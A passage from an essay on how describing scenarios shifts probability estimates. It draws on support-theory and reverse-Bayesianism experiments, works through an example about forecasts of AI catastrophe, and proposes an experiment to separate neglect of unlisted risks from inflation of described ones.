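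These experiments tested refinement, because rain and the sprinkler can occur together and each old possibility splits in two. Karni and Vierø designed their ratio rule for expansion. Christoph Becker and colleagues tested that rule in two experiments, described in a 2020 paper, by surprising participants with outcomes they had not foreseen. They found no systematic departure from reverse Bayesianism, even though the participants made well-known errors when updating on ordinary evidence.

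So people seem to keep the old ratios reasonably well in simple tasks. This supports the rule as a description of behaviour, but it does not settle the cases philosophers disagree about, where the person has to decide which ratios to keep. It is also little evidence of how much credence people give the new item. The experiments on unpacking suggest that the way someone describes the possibility easily influences that credence.

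### Correction or inflation

When an estimate rises after someone spells out a scenario, the scenario may have reminded people of a danger they had neglected, in which case the later estimate is better. The estimate may instead have risen because describing any danger makes it seem more likely, and then the earlier estimate was better.

The size of the rise doesn't show which explanation is right. The Istanbul forecasters gave 0.14% to a suspension of relations and 0.47% to a suspension after an invasion of Poland, so at least one figure was wrong. Perhaps the first group overlooked an invasion and should have answered 0.5% or more, or perhaps the second group found the story too persuasive and should have answered 0.1%. Neither event happened in 1983, but both groups had given very low probabilities, so the outcome doesn't show which group was closer.

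Other experiments give clearer hints. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and the median was 13.4. Another group gave a median of 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, which include all the "-ing" words. The lower figure seems to be the mistaken one, because the second description doesn't bring "-ing" words to mind. In a separate test, students given a minute to list examples found more than twice as many "-ing" words as words with "n" in that place. The fault-tree study also suggests that people neglect possibilities that aren't spelled out. Tetlock's exercises suggest that spelling them out inflates estimates, since probabilities that add up to more than one must include some that are too high, even if people's earlier estimates were too low.

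The same person can make both errors. Suppose the first forecaster's evidence justifies 7% for takeover and misuse and 3% for unlisted routes, including 2% for the accidental war. The table compares two people who count only a sixth of the probability of unlisted routes, as the participants without special knowledge of cars did. One judges described scenarios correctly, while the other overestimates each by half.

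| Person | Total before reading about the war | Total afterwards | Justified total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglects unlisted routes only | 7.5% | 9.2% | 10% |
| Also overestimates described routes | 11% | 13.7% | 10% |

Both people's totals rise, by 1.7 and 2.7 points, which moves one closer to 10% and the other further from it. Neither person can tell whether her total moved closer to 10% from the fact that the scenario made her more worried.

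Neglect is the likelier explanation for someone who has barely considered how AI could cause a catastrophe, or whose list of scenarios has no catch-all. Inflation becomes likelier the more scenarios a person has already read, because a new one has fewer overlooked dangers to remind them of. The Harvard results complicate this, since the people with the least information were the ones who seemed to overshoot. There is also no reason to think the errors cancel out. The car study's participants ignored most of what was missing, while the AI researchers' mean estimate rose by only three points when a question named a cause.

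An experiment could separate the effect of describing a scenario from the effect of any good reason it gives to change an estimate. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a new route to catastrophe, a new way of surviving, both or neither, and then ask everyone for the total probability of catastrophe. Support theory predicts that the first group's estimates would rise and the second group's would fall, whatever the merits of what they read. Asking again months later would show how much of each change lasted. Including a few scenarios that specialists had shown to be impossible would measure how far a description alone can move an estimate.
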